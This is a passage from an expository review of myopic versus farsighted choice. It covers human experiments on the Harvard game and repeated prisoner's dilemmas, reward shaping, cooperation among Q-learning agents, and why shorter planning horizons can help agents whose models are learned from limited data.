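If missing knowledge is the main obstacle, players should do better when the payoffs are easier to understand. *Individuals' insight into intrapersonal externalities* (Stillwell and Tunney, 2012) tested a simplified game in which a short-term choice always earned 10 points and a long-term choice 5. Each session had 150 "game units" and ended when they ran out. Each choice used between 1 and 3 units, and used more when a larger share of the player's last ten choices had been short-term. Always choosing the long-term option earned 750 points, and always choosing the short-term option earned 530.

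By the end of their eight sessions, most of the 49 players were choosing the long-term option for most of the session and switching to the short-term option when few units remained, which is the best strategy. Impatience for points would predict the opposite, because a short-term choice loses points only by ending the session sooner. A player would need a discount factor above about 0.99 to prefer always choosing the long-term option to always choosing the short-term one, compared with 0.87 in the version that Sims and colleagues used. The longer delay did not prevent learning, probably because the screen showed the lost units immediately. However, an impatient player might have treated each lost unit as an immediate penalty.

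Players could choose well without fully understanding the payoffs. Those who knew that short-term choices usually raised the rate at which they lost units tended to choose better in the next session. Some successful players wrongly thought that short-term choices always raised this rate, even after a long run of them had already pushed it to its maximum. Paying players according to their points made no detectable difference to their choices, so lack of effort was probably not the main reason for poor choices.

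In *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024) had 57 male students play 250 trials of a game with the same trade-off as the one Sims and colleagues used. A long-term choice earned 500 fewer points immediately but added 100 to each of the next ten rewards. The control group made the long-term choice 66 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for students in Sims and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that Yang and colleagues' students saw the exact size of each reward and not just whether they had won, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

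The other students first had to put a hand in ice-cold water and sing aloud while an observer watched. They chose the long-term option 55 per cent of the time, though the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to impulsiveness, but stress could also have slowed the students' learning. Both groups improved with practice.

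### Forgone rewards, feedback and impulsiveness

Some information makes players do worse. In *You don't want to know what you're missing* (Otto and Love, 2010), 78 students played 250 trials in which a long-term choice earned 20 fewer points immediately but added 7 points to each of the next ten rewards. One group saw only the points they earned. A second group also saw the points that the other option would have given on that trial (the forgone reward). For a third group, the researchers falsified the forgone rewards so that the long-term option appeared to give more points immediately.

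| Forgone rewards shown | Long-term choices | Points earned, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 67% |
| True | 21% | 51% |
| False | 90% | 93% |

Nineteen per cent of the students who saw the true forgone rewards chose the long-term option once and never again. Impatience could explain this, because they could see on every trial that the short-term option gave a larger immediate reward. But the true figures would also mislead a patient player who did not know how the game worked, because they made that immediate advantage more obvious and gave no information about later rewards.

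Otto and Love reproduce the pattern with a single learning mechanism. Their model updates the value of the chosen option from the reward earned and the value of the other option from the forgone reward. It also keeps a fading record of recent choices, so a later reward can still add to the value of an earlier choice. A run of long-term choices could therefore raise the estimated value of the long-term option by improving later rewards. But true forgone rewards keep raising the estimated value of the short-term option, so the model seldom makes such a run.

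Feedback about overall performance has had mixed results. Stillwell and Tunney describe an experiment by Tunney and David Shanks in which people who were regularly told how their results compared with the best possible learned to choose well over about 1,000 trials. In *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, Neth, Sims and Gray (2006) used a version with random rewards and gave players frequent feedback on their expected and optimal gains, but this did not reliably overcome melioration. They suggest that limited memory is part of the problem. Players who learn that their earnings are too low still have to work out which earlier choices were responsible.

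Missing knowledge is a less convincing explanation when players have been given explicit hints. Sims and colleagues review several experiments in which players received hints or fuller instructions, none of which eliminated melioration. The players may have doubted or misunderstood what they were told. But Warry, Remington and Sonuga-Barke, who ran one of these experiments, suggest that people may sometimes choose an immediate reward even when they know the other option is better in the long run.

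Studies of personality and addiction also seem to support impatience as the explanation. Sims and colleagues cite findings that people recovering from drug addiction, and people who score higher on a test of impulsiveness, are more likely to meliorate. But they suggest that impulsive people may switch between the options more often, which would make the long-term effects harder to learn. Models of choice do not easily distinguish impatience from a failure to learn. *Effects of emotion on prospection during decision-making* (2014) uses a model that estimates how much players value improving their future state compared with immediate reward. A low estimate could mean either that a player does not care about the future state or that they do not know how to improve it.

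The evidence for missing knowledge is stronger than the evidence for impatience, because people improve when they can more easily see the state or what they lose by choosing the short-term option. Impatience may still explain why some players keep choosing that option after someone has explained the game.

### Making the better choice pay immediately

With either kind of player, a designer can change the immediate rewards so that the better choice also looks better at once. Cheng, Gao and colleagues, in *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours*, suggest that people can overcome a poor choice when cues show a clear immediate outcome for the better one. Otto and Love's false figures had that effect but misled the players. An honest alternative is to calculate the later consequences of each action and include them in its reward:

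new reward = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the current state under the best policy, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. For the machine in the first section, with a discount factor of 0.9, a Good machine was worth 20 and a Worn one 18. The new rewards are:

- Good, gentle: 2 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 0
- Good, hard: 3 + 0.9 × 18 − 20 = −0.8
- Worn, gentle: 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 18 = 0
- Worn, hard: 1 + 0.9 × 18 − 18 = −0.8

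A myopic owner now uses the machine gently in both states. The term V(s) is the same for both actions, so it does not affect this choice, but it prevents the owner from collecting bonuses by cycling between the states. If the designer instead paid a bonus of 2 for every restoration, an owner who alternated between hard use and restoration would receive 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on, which is more than gentle use pays. Even a farsighted owner would then keep wearing the machine out to restore it. The formula adds each state's value on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so over an endless process the discounted bonuses always total −V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Because every policy's return changes by this same amount, the ranking of policies does not change.

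In the Harvard game, without discounting and ignoring the end of the game, a long-term choice adds 2/3 of a win to later rewards. Under the formula, the designer gives the player this bonus immediately and subtracts n/15 on each trial, where n is the number of long-term choices raising the current chance of winning, because the player has already received credit for those choices. The long-term option is then worth 2/3 of a win and the short-term option 1/3, whatever the player has done before, so a player can find the better option just by trying both.

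The designer must know enough about the problem to estimate V. Errors in the estimates don't change a farsighted agent's best policy, but they can change a myopic agent's. If the designer valued a Worn machine at 19 instead of 18, the new reward for using a Good machine would be 0.1 for hard use and 0 for gentle use, so the myopic owner would wear it out again.

People also respond to rewards changed in this way. In an online game, 186 players flew an aeroplane between six cities, and the most profitable route required them to accept a large loss along the way. The median player lost 18.75 points per trial with the original rewards, but gained 5 points per trial, counted in the original rewards, when the displayed rewards included the calculated bonuses. Bonuses based on rough estimates of V helped less, and bonuses from a simple rule that did not follow the formula brought no significant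 improvement. In a second experiment with 316 players, the bonuses helped when the screen showed them already added to the rewards, but not when players had to do the addition themselves.

The same method helped people finish real tasks. Participants in a third experiment could earn $20 by completing five writing assignments before a distant deadline. When each assignment carried points or virtual dollars reflecting how much closer it brought them to the $20, 85 per cent finished all five, compared with 56 per cent in the control groups. Giving every assignment the same number of points did not help. In a fourth experiment, people could work on a project worth $20, one worth $1, or both. Only 11 per cent spent time on the $1 project when the points followed the formula, compared with 33 per cent without points and 42 per cent when the points depended only on each task's length. More people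 finished the $20 project with the formula than without points (42 against 35 per cent), but the difference was not statistically significant.

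## Repeated games in which another player reacts

In the Harvard game, a player's choices change later rewards according to a fixed rule. Often, though, later rewards depend on how another player reacts to those choices. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher reward in the current round whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so a myopic player always defects. Two myopic players therefore get 1 each per round, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

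### Grim trigger

A player can discourage defection by punishing it. The harshest way to do this is grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. A player who knows the opponent is doing this faces a Markov decision process with two states. While the opponent is still cooperating, cooperation earns a reward of 3 and changes nothing, whereas defection earns 5 and ends the opponent's cooperation. After that, the best reply is to defect too, which earns 1 per round. Defecting is like running the machine from the first section hard, except that nothing can restore the earlier state.

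Let δ (delta) be the probability that the game continues after each round, which affects expected totals exactly as a discount factor does. Write T for the temptation to defect (5), R for the reward for mutual cooperation (3) and P for the punishment of mutual defection (1). Cooperating throughout is at least as good as defecting at once if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

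With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. At that value the game lasts one more round on average, so a defector gains 2 now and expects to lose 2 later.

In every round, a player weighs the same gain from defecting against the same loss of future cooperation, so a player who does best by cooperating at the start has no reason to defect later. The threat of punishment is also credible. If both players use grim trigger and one has defected, each expects the other to defect and does best by defecting too. A known final round would give players a reason to defect, because a defection in that round goes unpunished.

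### People playing a grim-trigger robot

When two people play each other, their choices may depend not only on foresight but also on uncertainty about what the other will do or concern for the other's earnings. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed these complications by having people play a computer program that they knew used grim trigger. Players earned 120 points for defecting alone, 75 for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection and 15 for cooperating alone, so the threshold was again 1/2. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the rules, and before each choice the screen showed what the program was about to do. Players only had to weigh 45 extra points now against 45 fewer in every later round.

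Each person played 24 games, four at each of six continuation probabilities. A first group of students and a group of online workers played mostly short games, while a later group of students played longer ones.

| Sample | Continuation probabilities | Games in which cooperating was best | Choices per person | People who made every choice correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 students | 0.1, 0.25, 0.33, 0.4, 0.67, 0.7 | 8 of 24 | 48 | 2 |
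| 149 online workers | 0.1, 0.25, 0.33, 0.4, 0.67, 0.7 | 8 of 24 | 48 | 1 |
| 101 students | 0.1, 0.4, 0.67, 0.75, 0.8, 0.85 | 16 of 24 | 99 | 3 |

People took the future into account. In the first group of students, cooperation in the opening round rose from about 10 per cent at a continuation probability of 0.1 to 76 per cent at 0.7. Duffy and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments between people that cooperation over the same range would rise only from 46 to 56 per cent among inexperienced players, and from 16 to 63 per cent after 25 games. Knowing the opponent's strategy seems to make people more sensitive to the horizon. But their cooperation rose gradually, although it should have jumped from zero to 100 per cent at a probability of 0.5. At 0.4, more than half of both original groups opened by cooperating, although defection was better.

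Duffy and colleagues sort the play within each game into six types. Four are cooperating throughout or defecting throughout, each of which could be right or wrong for that game. The other two are cooperating after defecting, and cooperating at first but then defecting for the rest of the game. Most people mixed several types. Of the 249 people in the original groups, ten cooperated in every round of every game and two always defected.

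No discount factor can explain why people cooperated after defecting. By then the program would defect for ever, so cooperating earned 15 points instead of 30 and brought no later benefit. Yet 52 per cent of the students, 54 per cent of the online workers and about 60 per cent of the later group at least once cooperated after defecting. This became rarer with practice but never disappeared.

Switching from cooperation to defection became more common with practice in both original groups. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing" and suggest that players were trying to guess the last round because they mistakenly believed that a game was due to end once it had lasted a while. About three quarters of the people in the whole experiment switched at least once, though some of these switches were probably accidental. A few players in the short games got lucky and earned more than the best policy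 would have, but nobody in the longer games did.

Impatience is again a poor explanation, since a session took about an hour and players were paid at the end. Players who described themselves as patient cooperated more, but only among those with lower scores on a reasoning test. Duffy and colleagues take this to mean that people who do not work out the problem fall back on habits from outside the laboratory.

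Always cooperating would have earned most participants more points in the longer games, because it suited most of those games, but not in the shorter ones. In the longer games, the rule would have earned 7,425 points, 97 per cent of the 7,650 that the best policy earned, and about 86 per cent of participants earned less than the rule would have. In the shorter games, it would have earned 3,600 points out of 4,050, and most participants earned more.

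### The Harvard game with two players

In Apesteguia (2001), *The Two-Person Harvard Game*, each player's choices also affect a partner. Let x be the number of times a player took the short-term option, A, in the last ten choices, including the current one, and let y be the partner's number. The options pay:

- A: 16 − 0.8x − 0.2y
- B: 10 − 0.8x − 0.2y

Option A always gives the player 6 points more than option B immediately, but each choice of A lowers the player's score by a total of 8 points, and the partner's by 2, over ten choices. A player with a discount factor above about 0.93 should therefore choose B, whatever the partner does, except in the last seven of the 120 periods, when A is better.

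If both players follow this rule, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and each earns 1,194 points. Melioration predicts that both will choose A every time and each earn 745. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a farsighted player doesn't need to trust or threaten the partner, because choosing B raises the player's own total even if the partner never chooses it.

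Sixty students played in 30 fixed pairs, ten pairs for each of three levels of information.

| What players knew | Share of A in the first 40 periods | Share of A in the last 40 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own points | 75% | 88% |
| Also the partner's previous choice | 70% | 89% |
| Own points, and that repeated A lowers both players' payoffs while repeated B raises them | 57% | 67% |

Only one of the 60 players came close to the equilibrium strategy. Practice again moved people towards the short-term option. Half of those who received the description of the payoffs settled into alternating between A and B, and some said they chose B occasionally to maintain A's payoff.

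As in the one-player game, how the players explored was part of the problem. Hardly anyone tried their less frequent option, usually B, for more than two periods in a row, and nobody did so for more than six, although a switch to B takes ten periods to have its full effect. Players could not learn much from seeing their partner's choices, because so few partners persisted with B. Apesteguia's experiment had no group that played alone, so it cannot show whether having a partner made matters worse.

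### Uncertainty about the other player

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation pays only if the other player rewards it. Suppose a player believes that the opponent uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects, and must choose between the same two strategies. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger earns (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) more than constant defection against an opponent who also uses grim trigger. Against a constant defector, it loses 1 point in the opening round. It is therefore the better choice if

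p × (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − p

At a discount factor of δ = 0.6, cooperation is worthwhile only if the player assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to the opponent using grim trigger. The required probability falls to 1/5 at δ = 0.75 and to about 1/17 at δ = 0.9. A longer horizon never reduces it to zero, because defecting is the best reply to a constant defector at any discount factor. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Cooperation* (2026) that people in earlier experiments cooperated less in games where the required probability was higher.

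In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play the repeated game against learning algorithms, some built to imitate people and others to maximise profit. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's choices better when they played against a profit-maximising algorithm than when they played against one that imitated people.

### When both players are learning

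A learning agent usually treats the other player as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is correct if the other player's policy is frozen and wrong if that player is also learning. The agent's estimated action values reflect the other player's past behaviour. If that player has since changed its policy, the same action in the same state leads to different results, and the usual guarantees that the estimates converge to the correct values no longer hold.

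Even farsighted agents can end up defecting permanently. Suppose two agents begin by choosing at random. Against a random opponent, cooperation earns 1.5 per round on average and defection earns 3. Nothing an agent does affects its opponent's later choices, so defection is better at every discount factor and both agents learn to defect. From then on, an agent that tries cooperating alone gets 0 instead of 1. An agent can discover the benefit of cooperating only while its opponent follows a policy that rewards cooperation.

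Agents that do not look ahead at all do no better. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* simulated pairs of agents that compared only the average past reward of each action. After 1,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, nearly all the pairs were defecting, apart from occasional random choices.

Kasberger and colleagues varied the discount factor of pairs of Q-learning programs with a memory of one round. A program received 50 for defecting alone, 12 for cooperating alone, 25 for mutual defection and 32, 40 or 48 for mutual cooperation. At those three cooperation payoffs, grim-trigger strategies can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least 0.72, 0.4 and 0.08 respectively. The researchers tested discount factors of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95, so farsighted players could sustain cooperation in 11 of the 12 combinations. For each combination, they trained 1,000 pairs, typically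 until the programs' policies had stopped changing, and then recorded 1,000 rounds of play.

At a discount factor of 0.5, the programs almost never cooperated, even with the two higher rewards. At 0.75 with a reward of 40, they cooperated in 0.35 per cent of rounds, whereas people in laboratory experiments cooperated in about 60 per cent. The programs generally cooperated more at higher discount factors, but never in more than 60 per cent of rounds. With a reward of 48, their cooperation fell when the discount factor rose from 0.9 to 0.95, as it did among people. People cooperated more than the programs in all 12 combinations of discount factor and reward, and the difference was significant in eight.

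The programs' training affected these results. With much more random exploration, they cooperated slightly more than people at a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 40 or 48, but in most other combinations they cooperated less than they had with less exploration. The strategies they learned help explain why cooperation stayed below 60 per cent. Some programs learned to cooperate only after a round in which both had defected. Two such programs alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and with a reward of 48 they average 36.5 per round. Hardly any programs learned grim trigger when they always trained with the same partner. When the researchers rematched programs within larger groups, grim trigger became common and the alternating strategy disappeared.

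Grim trigger also does badly when players make random moves. Suppose each player remembers only the last round and chooses at random a tenth of the time, so that one in twenty intended cooperations becomes a defection. Under grim trigger, mutual cooperation then breaks down after about ten rounds on average. It resumes only when both players cooperate by chance in the same round, which takes about 400 rounds on average. Win-stay, lose-shift is more forgiving. It cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. After a single slip, two players who use it defect together once and then return to cooperation.

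Such mild punishment deters only players with a longer horizon. Someone who always defects against win-stay, lose-shift gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, compared with 3 every round for cooperating. The defector gains 2 in one round and loses 2 in the next, so no discount factor below 1 makes cooperation worthwhile. If mutual cooperation paid 4, the defector would gain 1 and then lose 3, and cooperation would be worthwhile for any discount factor above 1/3.

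Even above that threshold, agents that never stop exploring may not cooperate for long. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied agents that keep moving between strategies. They argue that an agent tends to abandon a strategy when the values of its two actions are close, because chance results can then change which value is higher. From this they derive a formula for the discount factor above which win-stay, lose-shift is more stable than constant defection. The table compares the thresholds when the temptation is 5, the punishment is 1 and the payoff for cooperating alone is 0.

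| Lowest discount factor at which … | Mutual cooperation pays 3 | Mutual cooperation pays 4 |
|---|---|---|
| cooperating is best against grim trigger | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| grim trigger is worth trying if the opponent is equally likely to use it or always defect | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| cooperating is best against win-stay, lose-shift | none below 1 | 0.33 |
| win-stay, lose-shift is more stable than constant defection, with almost no exploration | none below 1 | 0.67 |
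| the same, with a tenth of choices random | none below 1 | 0.85 |

The formula is an approximation, but it predicted well whether cooperation or defection would dominate in simulations of 13,680 combinations of settings. Constant defection remained an equilibrium throughout, and grim trigger almost never appeared.

Agents can also escape from mutual defection. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, two Q-learning agents that initially always defect will learn win-stay, lose-shift. The proof relies on self-play, in which the agent in effect learns against a copy of itself, so both players change their policies together. Simulated agents that learn separately still cooperate most of the time in that setting but keep switching strategies.

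The horizon has a similar effect in larger groups. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) reports negligible cooperation at discount factors of 0.7 or less among Q-learning agents that play their neighbours on a grid. Language models can also respond to a discount factor. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), they played a game in which players gossip about one another and can give up some of their own payoff to help another player. Most models, especially those built for reasoning, cooperated more as the factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99. Unlike the Q-learning agents, the language models reasoned about the factor in writing.

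A longer horizon does not always help cooperation. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), agents on a grid cooperate more when they receive extra reward for a good reputation. This effect grows with the discount factor but vanishes when the factor is very high, because distant rewards count almost as much as the local advantage that reputation gives to groups of cooperators.

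Barfuss and Mann found another exception in an earlier paper, *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (2022). They derived equations for the average course of learning when agents see only part of the state of their shared environment. In some social dilemmas, these agents learned to cooperate where fully informed ones did not, often with more exploration and less weight on future rewards. Seeing less can therefore sometimes help all the agents when several learn at once, whereas hidden states made it harder for players of the Harvard game to find the better option.

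## Short and long planning horizons when the model is learned from data

In a new environment, an agent usually has to estimate from experience how its actions affect later states, and its estimates contain errors. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that such an agent can do better by planning with a discount factor lower than the true one.

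The evaluation discount factor is part of the problem and determines how good a policy is, while the designer can freely choose the planning discount factor. The agent estimates a model from its data, treats the model as correct, and computes the best policy for it using the planning factor. If the model is correct, the only reason to lower the planning factor is to save computing time. If the model is wrong, lowering the planning factor can also lead to a better policy, even when policies are evaluated with the evaluation factor.

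### How a farsighted planner is misled by chance

In the version of the machine from the first section whose condition depends only on the weather, hard use is always the better choice. It earns 3 instead of 2 when the machine is Good, and 1 instead of 0 when it is Worn. If the machine is Good at the next step with probability 1/2 and otherwise Worn, hard use earns 2 per step on average.

The owner knows the rewards and knows that a Worn machine recovers half the time. To find out what happens to a Good machine, the owner tries hard use twice and gentle use twice. With probability 1/16, the machine is Worn after both hard uses and Good after both gentle ones. An owner who treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities concludes that hard use always causes wear and gentle use never does.

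In this mistaken model, a Good machine that is used gently is worth 1/(1 − γ/2) more than a Worn one. Gentle use gives up 1 now to secure that advantage at the next step, so it seems worthwhile when γ/(1 − γ/2) > 1, which means γ > 2/3. An owner with this model who plans with γ = 0.9 therefore uses the Good machine gently and averages 1.5 per step, while one who plans with γ = 0.5 uses it hard and averages 2.

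More data would also solve the problem. With ten trials of each kind of use, the chance of results this misleading is about one in a million.

Jiang and colleagues explain the general effect by counting policies. They keep the rewards fixed and ask how many policies could be optimal if the actions led to different states. For the machine's rewards, the answer depends on the planning factor as follows:

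- **Below 1/3:** only hard use in both states can be optimal, whatever the owner believes about wear.
- **Between 1/3 and 1/2:** using a Good machine hard and a Worn one gently can also be optimal.
- **Above 1/2:** any of the four policies can be optimal.

Jiang and colleagues prove that raising the discount factor never removes a policy from this set. At a factor of 0, the set contains one policy if no state has two actions tied for the highest immediate reward. At a factor close to 1, it contains at least |A|^(|S| − 2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, unless the highest immediate reward is the same in every state. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

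A planner with more policies to choose from is more likely to overfit, which means choosing a policy that suits the chance features of its data. Similarly, a complicated curve drawn through a few noisy measurements may predict new measurements badly. A lower planning factor reduces overfitting by excluding policies in advance, but it may exclude the best one.

### The bound on planning loss

The planning loss is how much less the agent's policy earns than the best policy, measured in the real environment with the evaluation factor and from the starting state where the gap is largest. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

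loss ≤ R × (γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √[ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n)]

The symbols mean:

- γₑ is the evaluation factor and γ the planning factor, which is no higher than γₑ.
- R is the largest possible reward, and no reward is negative.
- n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state.
- |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning factor, given the rewards.
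- δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.

The term before the plus sign is the loss from ignoring later rewards. It equals R times the difference between the true horizon, 1/(1 − γₑ), and the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). It falls to zero as the planning factor approaches the evaluation factor, and more data does not change it.

The other term is the loss caused by errors in the model. It grows with the square of the planning horizon, and grows further because a longer horizon allows more policies. Four times as much data halves this term. A short horizon therefore gives the lower total when data are scarce, and the best horizon lengthens as data accumulate.

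However, the bound is very loose. The table shows its two terms for ten states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, an evaluation factor of 0.99 and δ = 0.05. For simplicity, every row uses the full count of 1,024 policies.

| Planning factor | Planning horizon | Cost of ignoring later rewards | Cost of model errors, n = 20 | Cost of model errors, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1.2 | 0.005 |
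| 0.5 | 2 | 98 | 4.7 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 117 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 11,700 | 52 |

The highest possible return in such a problem is 100, so no policy can lose more than that. With 20 trials of each action in each state, the bound's two terms add up to more than 100 in every row, so it gives no information about the loss. With a million trials, the lowest total is 52, at the true discount factor. The bound explains why the best horizon should lengthen with more data, but not how long it should be in a particular problem.

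This bound also assumes that the agent knows the rewards. Jiang and colleagues prove a similar bound for agents that estimate the rewards too. It depends on how closely the policies' predicted returns can fit random noise, rather than on the number of policies.

### Random decision problems

To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 decision problems with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, with random probabilities, and the average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. The evaluation factor was 0.99.

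The agent learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten random actions each, which gave it an average of 2.5 to 25 observations of each action in each state. The researchers created 1,000 data sets of each size for every problem, planned with eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and tested the resulting policies in the true problem.

An intermediate discount factor typically did best. With more data, the best factor rose on average from a little over 0.4 to about 0.65, and it tended to rise in almost every individual problem. These averages correspond to horizons of two or three steps, far below the true horizon of 100 steps.

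These averages probably make short horizons look better than they are. Several factors often lead to the same policy, and the researchers broke such ties at random. If every factor from 0.5 upwards gave the best policy, random choice among the tested values would produce an average best factor of about 0.75, even with a perfect model.

The average loss was also small, at no more than about 4 even with a poorly chosen factor, compared with a return of around 80 for a good policy. Bad choices do little harm in random problems because each action can lead to half of the states, so the effects soon fade. The effects would last longer in a problem where a machine stays worn until someone restores it.

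*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) shows that a discounted planner may never reach a goal even when it can. In its example, six positions lie in a row, and the agent starts at one end with the goal at the other. Each step costs 1 at the start, whether the agent moves or stays, 2 at each of the four positions in between, and nothing at the goal. Going to the goal costs 9 in total, whereas staying at the start costs 1 at every step for ever. Yet an agent with a discount factor below about 0.84 stays at the start, even if its model is perfect. A factor of 0.65, near the top of the range that did best in the random problems, would be far too low here.

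The designer therefore has to choose the discount factor for each problem. Jiang and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, planning with part of the data and testing the policy on the rest. At each sample size, this did nearly as well as the best of the fixed factors they compared. But a test model estimated from few observations has its own errors, which can make a myopic policy look better than it is.

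They found a similar pattern when the agent had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations. The best planning depth rose as the number of simulations increased from 5,000 to 100,000.

### Problem structure and limited observation

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) replaces the loose bound with one that depends on how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state and how much the values of the states differ. If either is small, the agent loses little by planning with a short horizon.

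The new bound is tighter than the earlier one when the model is fairly accurate or the planning factor is close to 1. But calculating it requires the true model, which the agent does not have. The bound is therefore more useful for judging what kind of problem suits a short horizon than for choosing an exact planning factor.

Lefebvre and Durand also studied agents that cannot tell all the states apart. They generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and then merged the states into eight, six, four, two or one. Each merged state had the average rewards and transitions of the states it replaced. For each problem they found the threshold factor above which the best policy no longer changes. The threshold tended to be lower when the agent could distinguish fewer states. With only one state it was zero, so a myopic agent did as well as any other.

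This comparison applies only within the merged problem, and the myopic policy may still do badly in the real one. It does badly in the Harvard game, where all states look alike to the player.

In a second experiment, Lefebvre and Durand used CartPole, a standard test in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They added different amounts of noise to the agent's sensors and trained ten agents for each combination of noise level and discount factor. Without noise, agents with the highest factor, 0.98, earned the most reward. With moderate noise, agents with a lower factor could do better. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task. The agents learned a policy directly, without first estimating a model, so the advantage of a shorter horizon is not limited to explicit planning.

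### Outside events and inferred rewards

Some later rewards depend on events that the agent cannot influence. A hospital allocating beds in a pandemic, for example, does not control how many patients will arrive. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, consider an agent that knows how its own actions work but predicts such outside inputs imperfectly. Their bound has the same cost of ignoring later rewards as the one by Jiang and colleagues. The cost of model errors is now proportional to

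(γ/(1 − γ)) × (largest error in the predicted input probabilities) × (largest effect of the inputs on returns)

At γ = 0 this cost is zero, because a myopic agent does not use the predictions.

One experiment used a version of CartPole in which the reward depended on the cart's position. A safe zone in the middle gave a reward of 0.5 per step, a zone to one side gave 1.25, and anywhere else gave −0.25. In some episodes the high-reward zone stayed where it was, and in others it changed sides at 90 per cent of steps. The agents planned as if it never moved. When the zone did stay still, a longer horizon helped them give up some immediate reward to reach it. When it moved, planning far ahead could be disastrous, and agents with shorter horizons did better by staying in the safe zone.

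This supports adjusting the horizon to how predictable the situation is. But the lowest discount factor in the experiment was 0.92, which corresponds to a horizon of more than 12 steps, so even the agents with the shortest horizon were far from myopic.

In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent observes an expert and infers a reward function that would explain the expert's choices. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the effects of actions fixed and count the policies that are optimal for at least one reward function, whereas Jiang and colleagues fix the reward function and vary the effects of actions. In both analyses, the number of policies grows with the discount factor, and the resulting bound has one term for ignoring later rewards and one for errors due to limited data.

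Xu and colleagues tested two algorithms on four grid-world tasks, with an expert whose discount factor was 0.99. They measured how often the learned policy and the expert chose different actions. The best discount factor was below 0.99 in every task and with every amount of data. It started high, fell sharply as the first demonstrations were added, and then gradually rose.

Xu and colleagues suggest that, with very few demonstrations, a long horizon helps the agent choose actions in states where it has not seen the expert act. With somewhat more data, overfitting becomes the greater problem. With plenty of data, one of the algorithms also did well at low discount factors because it could copy the expert state by state. A short-sighted agent can therefore imitate a farsighted expert without looking ahead. The short horizon here addresses errors in estimating the expert's reward, not a reward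 that its designers misspecified.

### Other ways to allow for errors

If a short horizon helps mainly by preventing overfitting, another method might do the same without ignoring later rewards. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, prove that lowering the planning factor from γₑ to γ gives the same policy as keeping γₑ and changing the model's transition probabilities to

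(1 − ε) × estimated probabilities + ε × shared probabilities, where ε = (γₑ − γ)/γₑ

The shared probabilities are the same for every state and action, so they add the same amount to every action value and do not affect which action is best. The best policy is therefore the same as in the estimated model with a discount factor of γₑ(1 − ε), which equals γ. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5, for example, has the same effect on the policy as assuming that, about half the time, the next state depends on neither the current state nor the action.

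That assumption may be sensible after two observations but not after two thousand, and a lower discount factor gives the assumption the same weight in both cases. Rathnam and colleagues point out that this is a mistake, because an agent should rely more on estimates based on more data. The problem is worst when the agent has tried some actions often and others rarely.

An alternative is to add a fixed number of imaginary observations to the data, which matter less as real ones accumulate. Suppose the owner who drew the wrong conclusion from four trials adds one imaginary Good result and one imaginary Worn result for each kind of use. The estimated chance that the machine will be Good next is then 3/4 after gentle use and 1/4 after hard use, instead of 1 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, gentle use seems to add only about 0.73 to later rewards, less than the 1 it gives up in immediate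 reward, so the owner correctly uses the machine hard without shortening the horizon.

If hard use did cause wear, as in the original problem, three trials of each action in each state would be enough for this owner to choose gentle use. An owner who lowered the discount factor to 0.4 would keep using the machine hard no matter how much evidence of wear accumulated.

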